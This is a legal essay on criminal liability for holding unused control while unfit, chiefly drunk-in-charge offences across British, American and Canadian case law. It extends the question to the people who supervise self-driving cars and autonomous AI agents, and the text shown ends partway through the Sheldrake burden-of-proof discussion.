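# Liability for holding the power to intervene over an autonomous system

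## What it means to be in charge without acting

A person can commit a crime by having control of a dangerous thing while unfit to use it, even if they never use it. The familiar British example is being drunk in charge of a motor vehicle. A court can convict someone who drinks past the legal limit and falls asleep in the driver's seat of a parked car with the keys in hand. Under section 5 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, a person over the alcohol limit commits an offence by driving, attempting to drive or being "in charge" of a motor vehicle on a road or other public place. Section 4 contains a matching offence for a person in charge while unfit to drive through drink or drugs. Lawmakers now have to decide whether this kind of liability suits people who ride in self-driving cars, supervise vehicles remotely, or run AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

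*Crown Prosecution Service v Thompson* (2007), a High Court case, is close to a textbook example of being in charge without acting. Late one evening, police found a man asleep across the front seats of his company van in a supermarket car park. The keys were in the ignition, the heater fan was running and an open bottle of wine was on the passenger seat. His breath contained 106 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres, about three times the limit of 35. He told the police he was going home in the morning. The local magistrates accepted that he had not intended to drive, and acquitted him. The High Court quashed the acquittal and sent the case back. The statutory defence requires the accused to prove that there was no likelihood of driving while still over the limit, so a lack of intention to drive is not enough on its own. The man had planned to drive once he felt "alright", and he did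 not know when he would be back under the limit.

One reason to convict a drunk man found asleep on the front seats of a car is prevention. Glover (2006), in *Sheldrake, Regulatory Offences and Reverse Legal Burdens of Proof*, quotes a 1989 judgment in which Lord Justice Taylor reasoned that Parliament wanted to stop people driving while unfit. The offence must therefore cover people who have not begun to drive but may decide to while still drunk. A charge of attempting to drive often comes too late to prevent this. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance gives the example of a car owner whom a robber held up at knifepoint just as he opened his car door. The robber drove off, and when the owner went to the police station to report it, an officer smelt alcohol on him and arrested him for attempting to drive. The court held that opening a car door was merely preparation, and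 the sleeping man is no nearer to driving than the owner was.

Some judges have gone further and treated being in charge while drunk as wrong in itself. In 2004 the House of Lords, then the final court of appeal for English cases, ruled on the conviction of Peter Sheldrake, whom police had found asleep in his locked van in an Essex car park, as the East Anglian Daily Times reported. Lord Carswell wrote that being in charge of a vehicle while over the limit was anti-social in itself, and that a person who has drunk too much "should take steps to put it out of his power to drive". The history gives his view some support. As Glover recounts, Parliament created the offence in 1872 for people drunk in charge of a carriage, horse, cattle or steam engine, and extended it to motor vehicles in 1930. It did not add the defence for people who were not likely to drive until 1956. The offence also applied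 to things that can move without anyone's command, such as horses and cattle, before it applied to cars, which cannot do so when parked.

Parliament punishes being in charge less severely than driving. The Sentencing Council's *Drink driving* page gives the maximum penalty for being in charge as a £2,500 fine, three months in prison or both, and for driving as an unlimited fine, six months or both. The Isle of Man has its own traffic law, but a court there also punished a man who had been sleeping in a parked Volkswagen. In September 2026 iomtoday's *Man fined for being in charge of car while over cannabis limit* (2026) reported that he received a £650 fine and ten penalty points. His advocate had told the court that there was "absolutely no risk of him driving".

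### Action, omission and latent control

A drunk driver who hits a cyclist does harm. A person who stands by while harm happens commits an omission, which the criminal law generally punishes only if the person had a duty to act. *Reassessing Actus Reus* (Ashworth, 2023) gives the example of banking professionals, who commit an offence if they fail to report suspected money laundering. The drunk sleeper fits neither description, because he has done no harm and there was no impending harm that he ought to have averted. His offence is having latent control while drunk, meaning control that he could use but is not using.

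Criminal lawyers commonly teach that a crime requires an act, which is hard to reconcile with convicting someone who was asleep or who merely possessed something. Husak (2007), in *Rethinking the Act Requirement*, points out that New York State has more than 150 possession offences, and that possession is a state, not something a person does. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal statutes, tries to solve this by counting possession as an act if the possessor knowingly acquired the thing, or was aware of controlling it for long enough to have got rid of it. Husak replies that this is nonsense if taken literally, since he has not been performing a continuous act of possessing his socks ever since he bought them. He reads the Code as basing liability on either the earlier act of getting the thing or the later failure to give it up, rather than on possession itself.

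A prosecutor could likewise describe the sleeping driver's conduct as an act, taking the keys and drinking, or as an omission, failing to hand the keys to somebody else. Lord Carswell was criticising that omission when he spoke of putting driving out of one's power. Husak would probably replace the act requirement with a requirement of control, which he suggests would serve the same purpose better.

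In another of Husak's examples, a driver sees a pedestrian he would like to injure and does not brake. He cannot escape liability by arguing that he merely omitted to brake, because the omission was part of the larger act of driving. If the car is driving itself, however, there may be no act of driving for the omission to be part of. A prosecutor would then have to rely on the man's having switched the system on, a separate duty to brake, or the mere fact that he was in charge.

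A parked car is safe as long as the drunk person does nothing, so the worry is that he will use his control. A car that drives itself and sometimes makes mistakes can become dangerous because the person in the seat does nothing. Lord Carswell's advice does not carry over to that case, because giving away the keys to a parked car removes the risk, but giving up the only means of stopping a moving machine probably makes matters worse. A drunk person in the seat of a self-driving car brings both risks, since he may grab the wheel when he should leave it alone or sleep through the moment when he should take it.

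### Four powers to intervene

A power to intervene is the practical ability to take over, stop, veto or redirect a system that is acting by itself. The kind of power a person holds determines how much they can do and how quickly.

Taking over means doing the machine's job in its place. A driver who seizes the wheel has to steer from then on, and so does a remote driver, who steers or brakes a vehicle over a communications link. This power changes more than any other and is the hardest to use well, because the person often has only seconds to understand the situation before acting, and a wrong action can do more harm than doing nothing.

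Halting a machine only ends what it is doing. Pressing an emergency stop takes a moment and little skill, but it leaves everything where it was, which is not always safe. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is a new hazard, and a batch of payments that stops halfway leaves some suppliers unpaid.

A human uses a power to approve or veto before the system acts, and its effect depends heavily on what happens if the human stays silent. If the system must wait for approval, an approver who falls asleep mostly causes delay, although a drunk one may approve something they would have refused when sober. If the system goes ahead unless somebody objects, the veto is only as effective as the human's attention during the time allowed for objections. An organisation could describe either arrangement as "human approval", although a person who nods off is much more dangerous in the second.

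Advice is the weakest power to intervene. A remote assistant might tell a stuck robotaxi that it can pass a parked lorry, but the automated system still determines how to drive and whether to move at all. A person needs time to assess the scene and respond, so advice is useful for a stationary car but nearly useless against a collision two seconds away. Bad advice can still do harm if the system follows it.

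### Fitness, readiness and intervention duties

Lawmakers can attach different duties to these powers, and a lifeguard at a swimming pool shows how the duties come apart.

A fitness duty requires the person holding the power to be sober, rested, healthy and qualified. A lifeguard who is drunk on shift breaches it even if no swimmer is harmed. A readiness duty requires the person to be reachable, alert and able to use the power within the time available. A sober lifeguard who spends the shift on the phone in the changing room breaches it. An intervention duty requires the person to use the power when a defined event or danger calls for it. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer go under and stays put breaches it. Ashworth argues that a trained lifeguard who could reach a drowning swimmer in time should, in principle, go in after them, and that just calling the emergency services is not enough.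 He would limit duties to act to people who were present, or had a duty to be, and who could do what the law required. The law would also have to be clear about what it required of them.

The fitness duty is the easiest of these to enforce, at least for alcohol, because an officer can measure breath at any moment and the result does not depend on what the machine was doing. Readiness depends on how much warning the system gives. Someone who needs ten seconds to look up from a film and make sense of the road is ready for a system that gives a minute's warning but not for one that gives five seconds. An intervention duty matters only when a particular event occurs, and whoever drafts the duty has to define that event in advance.

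British law imposes a narrow fitness duty on a person in charge of a vehicle. The *Automated Vehicles* background papers, which the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission prepared for a consultation on self-driving cars, sort road traffic offences by the person each one applies to. Among the offences about a driver's condition, only those involving drink and drugs extend to a person in charge. The offences of driving without a licence, while disqualified or with poor eyesight apply only to somebody who is driving. So a person in charge who sleeps in a parked car has to be sober, but these offences do not require them to have a licence or good eyesight. Nor do the offences impose a readiness duty, since a sober person in charge may be asleep.

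### Driving automation and AI agents

Engineers classify automated cars partly by what each one leaves to the human. The standards organisation SAE International defines six levels, from Level 0, at which the human does all the driving, to Level 5, at which the system can drive in any conditions. *AB 2502* (2026), an analysis of a drunk-driving bill by California's Senate Committee on Public Safety, quotes the definitions in full. A person's duties are hardest to settle in the middle of the scale.

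At Level 2, which SAE calls partial driving automation, the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches for and responds to objects and events and supervises the system throughout. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the system does all of the driving under set conditions. SAE expects the human to be receptive to requests to intervene and to relevant failures elsewhere in the vehicle, and to respond appropriately. At Level 4, or high automation, the system also handles its own failures, "without any expectation that a user will need to intervene". Of the duties above, a Level 2 driver has the duties to be ready and to intervene at all times, a Level 3 user has to be ready for a request that may never come, and a Level 4 user has neither duty.

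The SAE definitions describe engineering, and a legislature can require more or less than SAE does. The definitions do not mention sobriety, for example. A person who is not expected to take over may still be able to, because a Level 4 car may have a steering wheel and somebody sitting behind it. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission thought that "in charge" would appear to cover anyone in a vehicle who had put themselves in a position to take over from an automated system. Parliament has since called such a person the "user-in-charge" in Part 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*.

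An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, on computers or in the world, with little step-by-step direction. A firm might give one access to its accounts and have it check invoices, query the doubtful ones and pay the rest. The agent operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and can stop it or change its instructions. California similarly defines the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is sitting there, the person who causes the technology to engage.

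A bookkeeper starts the invoice agent at noon, then goes out for a long lunch and drinks plenty of wine. She can halt the agent from her phone and may also be able to veto large payments, but she is doing neither. She is like the man asleep in his van, except that his van was stationary and her agent is paying bills. She is also not in a driver's seat where police could find her, and bookkeeping has no breath-alcohol limit. What may the law require of a person who can stop a machine that is acting on its own?

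## How courts decide who is in charge

Judges have to decide that someone held control of a thing before they can ask whether he was fit to hold it. Most statutes do not define being in charge, so they rarely help. Much of the case law concerns drunk people in parked vehicles. In these cases, judges look mainly at the person's position, whether he had the means of control, what he intended, and how likely he was to use his control while drunk. They disagree about how much each factor counts, so a man asleep in his car may be guilty in England but not in California.

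### The British offence

Section 12 of the Licensing Act 1872, which is still in force, created the original offence of being drunk in charge. Magistrates could originally impose a fine of up to forty shillings or up to a month in prison, with or without hard labour. The same sentence of the Act applied to anyone who was drunk "in possession of any loaded fire-arms". A drunk person could be guilty without riding the horse or firing the gun.

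For motor vehicles, prosecutors now rely on sections 4(2) and 5(1)(b) of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*. A person is unfit under section 4 if their ability to drive properly is impaired, but section 5 applies to anyone over the limit, however well they might have driven.

Sections 4 and 5 both make an exception for people who were not likely to drive, but Parliament worded them differently. Under section 5 the exception is a defence, so the court acquits a man even though he was in charge. Under section 4 the court also acquits him, but because it must treat him as if he had not been in charge at all. The wording of section 4 is odd because whether he was in charge at midnight depends partly on what he was likely to do at six in the morning.

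The maximum fine and prison term are lower for being in charge than for driving, but for many defendants the bigger difference is the effect on their licence. Under the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988, a court must normally ban a drink-driver for at least 12 months. It may ban a person who was only in charge, or put ten penalty points on their licence instead.

The leading case on the meaning of "in charge" is *DPP v Watkins* (1989). The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission explain that the High Court divided defendants into two groups. A defendant who owns the vehicle, lawfully possesses it or has recently driven it starts out in charge, and the court asks whether he has given up charge. If he has no such connection but was sitting in the vehicle or otherwise involved with it, the court asks whether he has taken charge. Which group the defendant falls into can decide a case when there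 is little other evidence. For example, a drunk owner who leans on his car to steady himself may well be in charge of it, even though a drunk stranger doing the same would not be.

Anderson-Brettell (2025), in *Drunk in Charge*, a note for the law firm Olliers, lists the factors that the judges in *Watkins* considered relevant:

- where the person was, and how far from the vehicle
- what he was doing
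- whether he had a key that fitted the ignition
- whether there was evidence that he intended to take or assert control, by driving or otherwise
- whether anyone else was in, at or near the vehicle, and the same details about them

The last factor matters because somebody else may have taken over. That does not always mean the owner is no longer in charge, since more than one person can be in charge of a vehicle at once. For example, a learner driver's supervisor is normally in charge along with the learner.

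### Where the person was

In Britain an owner can be in charge of a car without being in it. Anderson-Brettell gives the example of a motorist who drives to a pub for a couple of pints. He does not automatically give up control by getting out, so he may still be in charge of the car while he is at the bar. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, he remains in charge until he transfers control to someone else, or has gone some distance from the car in circumstances that show no intention of resuming control. He would probably no longer be in charge if he walked home and left the car until the following afternoon, but he probably still would be if he only crossed the road to buy a kebab.

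The driver's seat counts for much more in the many US states that extend their drunk-driving laws to people in "actual physical control" of a vehicle. *Brief of the Appellant Tina Simunek* (James, 2025), written on behalf of a woman whom police found asleep at the wheel, reviews a long run of these cases from South Dakota's highest court. In *Kirby v State* (1978), officers found a man behind the wheel, perhaps dozing, with the engine running, the parking lights on and the left wheels on the roadway. The court held that the police had good reason to believe he was in actual physical control, partly because the car could easily have resumed its journey. It quoted an Oklahoma judgment that a person who had put himself behind the wheel "could have at any time started the automobile and driven away".

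The same court acquitted a man who did set his vehicle moving. In *State v. Nekolite* (Zinter, 2014), a man drove to a dance, drank heavily and went out to his truck for a cigarette. While reaching across from the passenger side for the packet, he moved the gear shift, and the truck rolled forward and damaged someone else's property. McNulty explains in *No hands* that the majority overturned his conviction because he lacked the control needed to operate a vehicle "in the usual and ordinary manner". McNulty points out that this phrase came from the state's standard jury instructions, so the court in effect added elements to the statute.

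In *Nekolite*, the man caused damage but did not have the kind of control the law was aimed at, because he could not have steered or braked from where he was. A British court might have found him in charge before he opened the door, since he had recently driven the truck and there is no sign that he had handed it over to anyone. He would then have had to show that he was unlikely to drive it home.

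Canadian courts also presume, under the Criminal Code, that a person in the driver's seat was operating the vehicle, unless that person establishes that they did not sit there to set it in motion. The presumption does not apply to someone in the back seat, but the prosecution can still try to prove with other evidence that they were operating the vehicle.

### Whether the person had the means of control

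The means of controlling a car usually include a key, and the Crown Prosecution Service gives handing it to somebody else as an example of how to stop being in charge. Putting the key away may not be enough. In *State v Kitchens* (1993), another of the South Dakota cases that James reviews, a man had passed out in the driver's seat outside a convenience store with the engine off and the keys in his trouser pocket. The court upheld his conviction because the keys were "within quick and easy reach". He might have woken up, taken them out and driven on to the nearby street.

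Arizona's courts once tried to settle such cases with fixed rules. In *State v Zavala* (1983), the Arizona Supreme Court found that an unconscious driver had given up control by pulling off the highway and turning off the ignition. This kind of rule is easy for drivers to follow, but it works badly when they need to keep the engine running for heat.

In *State v Love* (1995), the same court abandoned fixed rules. An officer had found Victor Love asleep in a vehicle in the emergency lane of an interstate highway, with the engine running, his legs under the steering wheel and his head near the passenger seat. The trial court convicted him and the Court of Appeals agreed. The Arizona Supreme Court reversed the conviction and sent the case back. It held that the fact-finder must weigh all the circumstances, including whether the key was in the ignition, the driver's capacity and the vehicle's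 position on the roadway, and it did not mean this list to be complete. James takes from *Love* the objection that a driver could change the result of a "key in" or "key out" test with a flick of the wrist.

Weighing all the circumstances is fairer to somebody like Love, but it makes the law harder to predict. A driver cannot know whether he may run the heater until a jury has considered his case.

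Courts also disagree about vehicles that do not work. *My Car Is My Designated Driver* (Carson, 2021) reports that Alabama courts test for actual physical control by asking whether a person has the power to determine how a vehicle is used and moves. They have found such control even in people who sat behind the wheel of broken-down vehicles being towed on public roads. This may be consistent with the test, since a person in a towed vehicle may still be able to steer it.

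The Montana Supreme Court was more cautious about a man who had passed out at the wheel of a disabled truck. According to Justia's summary of *State v. Sommers*, he argued that he could not have been in actual physical control of a truck that he could not move. The court reversed his conviction because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that his inability to move the truck did not matter.

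Parliament dealt with part of this problem in the statute. When a British court considers how likely a person was to drive, it may disregard any injury to him and any damage to the vehicle. Otherwise a drunk man who had hit a tree could argue that he was unlikely to drive because the car was wrecked and his leg was broken. This power is narrower than the Alabama rule because it covers only injury and damage, so it would not obviously help prosecutors when a driver had run out of petrol.

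### What the person intended

*Watkins* lists intention among the factors that help to show whether a person was in charge, because a stranger who climbs into a car and tries the ignition is taking charge of it, while one who climbs in to get out of the rain may not be. Intention is also relevant to the defence, although it is not enough there by itself.

Maryland's highest court gave more weight to what the person was doing in the car. Police had found the defendant in *Atkinson v State* (1993) asleep in the driver's seat of a legally parked vehicle, with the key in the ignition and the engine off. The judges refused to hold that everyone who sits drunk in a car with the keys is in actual physical control of it. In a passage that James quotes, they doubted that the legislature meant to punish people who leave a tavern at closing time on a cold night and get into their cars for shelter. They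 quoted a South Dakota judge who had complained in a 1985 dissent that his colleagues were creating a new crime, "Parked While Intoxicated".

The Maryland judges told courts to ask whether the person was controlling the vehicle, was about to, or was merely using it as shelter. The evidence includes whether the engine was running, where the person and the key were, whether he was awake, whether the headlights were on, and whether the vehicle was legally parked. A sign that he had started the engine, or tried to, is probably the strongest evidence against him. But on the cold winter night the judges described, a person using the vehicle as shelter may have started the engine only for heat.

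South Dakota's judges upheld the conviction in *Kitchens*, but they accepted that in rare cases a person might be voluntarily sleeping off the alcohol with no intention of moving the vehicle. They cited a Minnesota man who had driven home, parked in his usual space and slept there for about three hours. Kitchens had stopped at a convenience store, and there was no sign that he lived there. He had also passed out with his hands on the wheel, which does not suggest that he had decided to stay.

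*State v Simunek* involved an attempt to apply that exception to a woman sleeping at a truck stop. In January 2022 a deputy sheriff in South Dakota found her slumped in the driver's seat with the engine running and an indicator blinking. It was around freezing outside. She said she had been travelling all day and had pulled over to rest. He arrested her for driving under the influence and found a glass pipe in the vehicle. A laboratory later found methamphetamine in her blood, but no alcohol. After a trial without a jury, the judge dismissed the charge of driving or control under the influence but convicted her of ingesting a controlled drug and possessing drug paraphernalia.

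James, her lawyer, argued on appeal that the drug evidence was inadmissible because the deputy had no reasonable suspicion that she was in actual physical control. He pointed out that travellers go to truck stops to rest and that, unlike in *Kitchens*, no beer cans were in view. He also asked the court to adopt the more flexible approach of *Love*. The South Dakota Supreme Court affirmed on 2 September 2025 without a full written opinion, according to its *Summary Dispositions* page. *Simunek* therefore adds nothing to the test for control, but it shows that the reach of the offence matters even to people who are not convicted of it, because a suspicion of control can lead to an arrest and a search.

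Judges have good reason not to rely on intention alone. The only direct evidence of it usually comes from the accused, who was drunk at the time and has an incentive to say that he was going to stay where he was. Even if he is telling the truth, he could have changed his mind later, for example after waking up cold.

### How likely the person was to use his control

British magistrates first decide whether the defendant was in charge of the vehicle, and then consider how likely he was to drive it. If he was in charge, section 5(2) of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* requires him to prove that there was "no likelihood of his driving the vehicle" while he was likely to be over the alcohol limit. The House of Lords upheld that burden of proof in *Sheldrake v DPP*.

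The defence is narrow because the accused has to rule out any likelihood that he would drive while over the limit. Showing that he probably would not have driven is not enough. He also has to account for the whole period until he is under the limit, which may last well into the next day. A man who finishes drinking at two in the morning and means to drive to work at seven therefore has no real defence, even if he sleeps soundly in between. The defence is much stronger if his wife is already on her way to collect him, provided he does not plan to come back for the car early the next morning.

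The Supreme Court of Canada made the likelihood of danger part of the offence in *R v Boudreault* (2012). In Canada, it is an offence to have "care or control" of a vehicle while impaired or over the legal alcohol limit. On a cold morning, a drunk man called a service that would drive him and his vehicle home. He got behind the wheel of his truck to wait, started the engine to keep warm and fell asleep. The driver sent by the service found him there and called the police. The trial judge acquitted him, the Quebec Court of Appeal convicted him, and the Supreme Court restored the acquittal.

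The majority held that the prosecution must prove that a person who was impaired or over the limit intentionally engaged in a course of conduct associated with a motor vehicle, in circumstances that created a realistic risk of danger to people or property. The risk must be more than a theoretical possibility, but it does not have to be probable. The judges described three ways it can arise. The person may change his mind and drive while still drunk, set the vehicle in motion by accident, or create a danger with a stationary vehicle through negligence or bad judgement.

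Canada's test is therefore wider than Britain's in one respect, because the danger need not come from driving. In *Nekolite*, a man looking for cigarettes knocked the gear shift and a truck rolled away, which is the kind of accident the Canadian judges had in mind. A British court applying the defence would ask only whether the man was likely to drive, and most people would not call knocking a gear shift driving.

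Under *Boudreault*, when a defendant claims that he had arranged another way home, the judge should ask whether the plan was concrete and reliable, and whether he was going to follow it. A defendant who has ordered a taxi and knows when it will arrive has a concrete plan, unlike one who vaguely expects a friend to turn up. Even a defendant with a good plan may be convicted if he had no sensible reason to be in the driver's seat, because a judge may conclude that he was too drunk to foresee the consequences of sitting there.

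American courts that use the test of actual physical control tend to look less far ahead than English courts. According to a law review article quoted in James, most ask whether the person was exercising control or was "imminently likely" to do so. A person's plan at two in the morning to drive at seven would therefore count less against them than it would in England, although it would hardly help their defence.

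### California's rule that driving needs movement

California's drunk-driving law does not cover a person who could drive a car but has not moved it. The law makes it a crime "to drive a vehicle" while under the influence, and in *Mercer v Department of Motor Vehicles* (1991) the state's Supreme Court held that driving requires evidence that the person moved the vehicle by choice. The Senate Committee on Public Safety explains, in its analysis of a 2026 bill on partly automated cars, that the court distinguished driving from being in actual physical control. Mercer had been slumped over the wheel of a legally parked car with the engine running, which would probably have been enough to convict him in Kitchens's state.

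Even a slight movement of the car counts as driving, and the prosecution can prove it without an eyewitness. In *People v Wilson* (1985), a man was sitting alone in the driver's seat of a car on a freeway, more than a mile from the nearest on-ramp, with the engine running. The court found sufficient evidence that he had driven there, since he could hardly have reached that spot any other way.

The California rule can also cover people whom a test of position and keys would miss. A drunk front-seat passenger may be driving if he grabs the steering wheel and makes the car move. A person may also be driving without using the engine, for example by letting the car roll down a hill. Both have chosen to use their control over the car. A man asleep beside his keys has not used his, so under the California rule he is not driving until he moves the car.

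The rule is clear, and it doesn't require predicting what a drunk man will do when he wakes up. But police who find him cannot arrest him for drunk driving without evidence that he has already driven, even if he says he is about to set off.

### The owner in the back seat

Suppose a man is over the drink-drive limit and asleep on the back seat of his own car. The car is legally parked in a pub car park open to the public, with the engine off and the keys in his pocket. He drove there sober. He has booked a taxi, due in twenty minutes, and plans to fetch the car the following afternoon, when he will be under the limit. None of the cases has exactly these facts, so the results in the table are predictions.

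| Law | Likely result | What decides it | Change most likely to reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing Act 1872, section 12, if the car were a horse-drawn carriage | Guilty if drunk | He owns the carriage and has not handed it over | He leaves a sober friend in charge of it |
| Road Traffic Act 1988, section 5(1)(b) | In charge, but not guilty if he proves his plans | Likelihood of driving | He has no taxi and means to drive at dawn |
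| Canada, *Boudreault* | Not guilty | No realistic risk of danger | He has no reliable way home and sits behind the wheel |
| Maryland, *Atkinson* | Not guilty | Position and use of the car as a shelter | He moves to the driver's seat and starts the engine |
| Arizona, *Love* | Probably not guilty | All the circumstances together | He sits behind the wheel with the engine running, ready to leave |
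| South Dakota, *Kitchens* | Probably not guilty | Position and evidence of a decision not to drive | He passes out at the wheel and has no taxi |
| California, *Mercer* | Not guilty | No movement of the car while drunk | Evidence shows that he moved it after drinking |

The taxi booking matters most in England. Without it, the man would still be in charge of the car and would have to prove in some other way that he was not going to drive. In Canada, not having the booking would weaken his case but not necessarily defeat it, because he is in the back and the prosecution has to prove the risk. In Maryland, he would still look like someone using his car as a shelter. In California, the booking makes no difference.

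If he still has a taxi coming but moves to the driver's seat and starts the engine to run the heater, his legal position in England is much the same, because he was already in charge. Magistrates may find his story harder to believe, though. In Canada, his case now closely resembles that of Boudreault, who was acquitted largely because he had arranged a way home. The move hurts him most in Maryland, because he is behind the wheel with the engine running.

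He could also give the keys to the landlord before he lies down. In England he would then have a good argument that he was no longer in charge, and he might not need to rely on the taxi for his defence. The American courts that weigh all the circumstances would have little reason to think he was about to drive. Giving up the keys would again make no difference in California.

If the prosecution proved that he had driven to the car park drunk, he could be convicted under any of these laws without proof that he was in control of the car while he slept. Even in Arizona, where the rule in *Love* favors people who pull over, the court noted that evidence of having driven there drunk supports a conviction for driving under the influence.

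## Arguments for and against punishing unused control

In most of the cases so far, the person in charge had hurt nobody. People who defend convicting him usually point to the harm he might have done. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person who controls a dangerous thing while unfit to use it may use it anyway.
2. If he does, he may cause grave harm.
3. The police cannot wait for the car to move, because by then they may be too late to stop it.
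4. The law should therefore intervene while he merely has control.

### Testing the preventive argument

Almost anyone with a car key might drive the car, so whether to punish him depends a good deal on how likely he is to do so. Glover retells a story from the parliamentary debates that led to the 1956 defence. A man left his car outside his house without its lights on and got rather drunk after dinner. He was in his pyjamas when the police came to ask about the car. They asked him to switch on the lights, and when he did, he was charged with being drunk in charge. He had control of a car and was unfit to drive it, but he was presumably going to bed and so was unlikely to drive.

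Drunk driving causes grave harm. The *Drinking and Driving Factsheet* from RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, reports that 230 people died in drink-drive accidents in 2016 and that drink-drivers killed or seriously injured 100 pedestrians that year. But these figures cover only people who drove. The danger from a drunk man asleep in a car park is the danger of a drunk journey multiplied by the chance that he would have made one. The maximum prison term for being in charge is half the maximum for driving, which would be proportionate if he had an even chance of setting off, but many sleepers must be far less likely to drive than that.

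Police who find someone drunk in a parked car have to act quickly, because an officer standing beside the car can do little once it pulls away. This is a good reason to let the officer take the keys until morning, but not to convict anyone. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, quote the philosopher Joel Feinberg's condition that a criminal law should prevent harm when no other means is equally effective "at no greater cost to other values". Once the police have found the man, taking his keys would be just as effective as convicting him and would harm him much less. The best reply is that the police find few of the people who sleep drunk in their cars, and only the threat of a conviction can influence the others.

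### From preventing harm to punishing people

Even if a rule prevents harm, the people who break it may not deserve punishment. Duff and Marshall distinguish two principles that writers since John Stuart Mill have tended to treat as one. Under the Harmful Conduct Principle, lawmakers have good reason to make conduct a crime if it wrongfully causes harm or creates a danger of it. Under the Harm Prevention Principle, they have good reason to make conduct a crime if doing so would efficiently prevent harm, even if some of the conduct is harmless. The Harmful Conduct Principle gives no reason to punish a sleeper who would not have driven, so a defender of the offence who wants to convict him must rely on the Harm Prevention Principle.

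Duff and Marshall's main example is the alcohol limit for drivers. A few people can drive safely when slightly over the limit and know that they can, perhaps because they have taken tests. Duff and Marshall still think a fixed limit can be justified, because drivers overrate their own skill, and the overconfident would be the first to use an exception for people who can drink and drive safely. Once a legislature has made a reasonable rule for everyone's safety, citizens ought to obey it. Someone who breaks it does wrong even if they endangered nobody, and that wrong is a reason to consider punishment.

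This reasoning applies fairly well to parked cars, since a drunk person is a poor judge of whether he will drive. Britain's exception for people who were not likely to drive is less open to abuse than one for people who tolerate alcohol well would be, because the defendant has to convince a court afterwards and cannot rely on his own drunken judgment.

Child and Hunt (2023) write in *Risk, pre-emption, and the limits of the criminal law* that much of the current literature describes a marked shift from criminalising harm towards criminalising risk. The offence of being drunk in charge, however, dates from the Victorian era, long before this shift became a concern.

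### Whether a crime needs an act

A different objection is that the sleeping man has not done anything. *Is there an act requirement in the criminal law?* describes the legal philosopher Michael Moore's strict version of the act requirement, under which criminal liability requires a willed bodily movement. A sleeping man makes no such movement, and his drinking earlier in the evening was lawful.

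Husak illustrates a problem with basing liability on an earlier act. The best-known purpose of the act requirement is to prevent punishment for thoughts. He imagines a law against thinking that the Brooklyn Bridge should be destroyed during the morning rush hour. A prosecutor could argue that the defendant met the act requirement by joining a terrorist training programme, which was certainly an act. Without an explanation of which earlier acts count, the requirement may not even rule out punishing thoughts.

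Husak would ask instead whether the accused had control over the thing for which the state wants to punish him. Husak thinks it makes no difference whether a bystander who watches a child drown is "acting". The lack of an act is no reason to let the bystander off if he could have saved the child, but it would be unfair to convict him of the death if he could not.

*Intoxication and the Act/Control/Agency Requirement (2012)* objects to this view because legal systems commonly convict extremely drunk people of things they did when they had lost control of their conduct. A man who has passed out drunk at the wheel has no control either. Husak does not claim to have a full answer, but he suggests asking whether there was a time when the defendant had enough control to prevent the harm and should have done so. He is thinking of cases like an epileptic driver who fails to take his medication and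 then has a seizure at the wheel. Similarly, the drunk driver could have given his keys to somebody else while he was still in the pub.

The sleeper is guilty because he controls the car, but it is fair to hold him responsible because he controlled how he came to be drunk in it. The offence therefore probably satisfies Husak's requirement in most cases. Satisfying the requirement removes an objection to punishment but doesn't supply a reason for it, since people also control things they shouldn't be punished for, such as which hats they wear.

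### Possession and remote harm

Possession offences also punish people for a state of affairs. Husak thinks some are clearly justifiable, such as a ban on private possession of nuclear weapons. The preventive argument for that ban is overwhelming because a single use would be catastrophic. The argument is much weaker for toy guns and graffiti instruments, which can also be illegal to possess in New York.

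A car, unlike contraband, is legal to own. Its owner is guilty only while he is both drunk and in charge of it, and he can end the offence by handing over the keys. The law therefore restricts him less than a ban on possession would. But he can commit the offence without acquiring anything, by having another drink while his car is outside.

A critic of possession offences based on risk could still accept two kinds. One requires proof that the possessor intended to commit some further crime, and the other punishes people who fail to keep a dangerous object safe. Being drunk in charge of a car is closer to the second kind. British prosecutors do not have to prove that the person intended to drive, as the High Court confirmed in a case summarised in LCCSA's *Crown Prosecution Service v Bate* (2004), a note from a London solicitors' association. When Lord Carswell said that a drinker should put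 it out of his power to drive, he was in effect telling him to lock up the car as he would a gun, so that he could not get at it himself.

Guns also raise the problem of remote harm, harm that occurs only if somebody makes a further choice. Duff and Marshall give the example of a man who leaves a gun and ammunition in his car, where a thief might find them. On one view, which they trace to A. P. Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, it is fair to blame the man for what the thief does only if he was somehow involved in the thief's choice, for instance by encouraging it. Duff and Marshall find it plausible that citizens have a wider responsibility not to make crime easy for others. Because such a responsibility would be vague, they add, a prudent legislature would set specific rules about storing guns.

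A drunk man in a parked car would himself make the further choice to drive, so he can't complain that the law is blaming him for a stranger's decision. He can still object that he hasn't made that choice yet and that the law should trust him not to drive. A sober man with a car key deserves that trust, but a man who has drunk four times the limit has made himself much harder to trust.

### Sheldrake and the burden of proof

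Peter Sheldrake, a maintenance fitter, parked in Stanway, Essex, on a February evening in 2001 after a call about a drainage problem. The East Anglian Daily Times reported that he drank a good deal and fell asleep in the driver's seat. His breath contained 144 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres. An expert calculated that, if his body eliminated alcohol at an average rate, he would have been over the limit until about 11.40 the next morning. Sheldrake said he had tried to arrange a lift with a friend, but he had no evidence of this and admitted that he had not called a taxi. The magistrates convicted him and ordered him to do 160 hours of community service.

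Both sides accepted that the defendant had been in charge. They disputed who had to prove what about the likelihood of his driving, and whether the *Road Traffic Act 1988* was compatible with the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights. If he bore the *legal burden*, he had to satisfy the court that there was probably no likelihood of his driving while over the limit. If he bore only an *evidential burden*, he had to point to enough evidence to make this arguable, and the prosecution then had to prove a real risk that he would drive. Magistrates who cannot decide whether there was such a risk must convict him if he bears the legal burden and acquit him if he does not.

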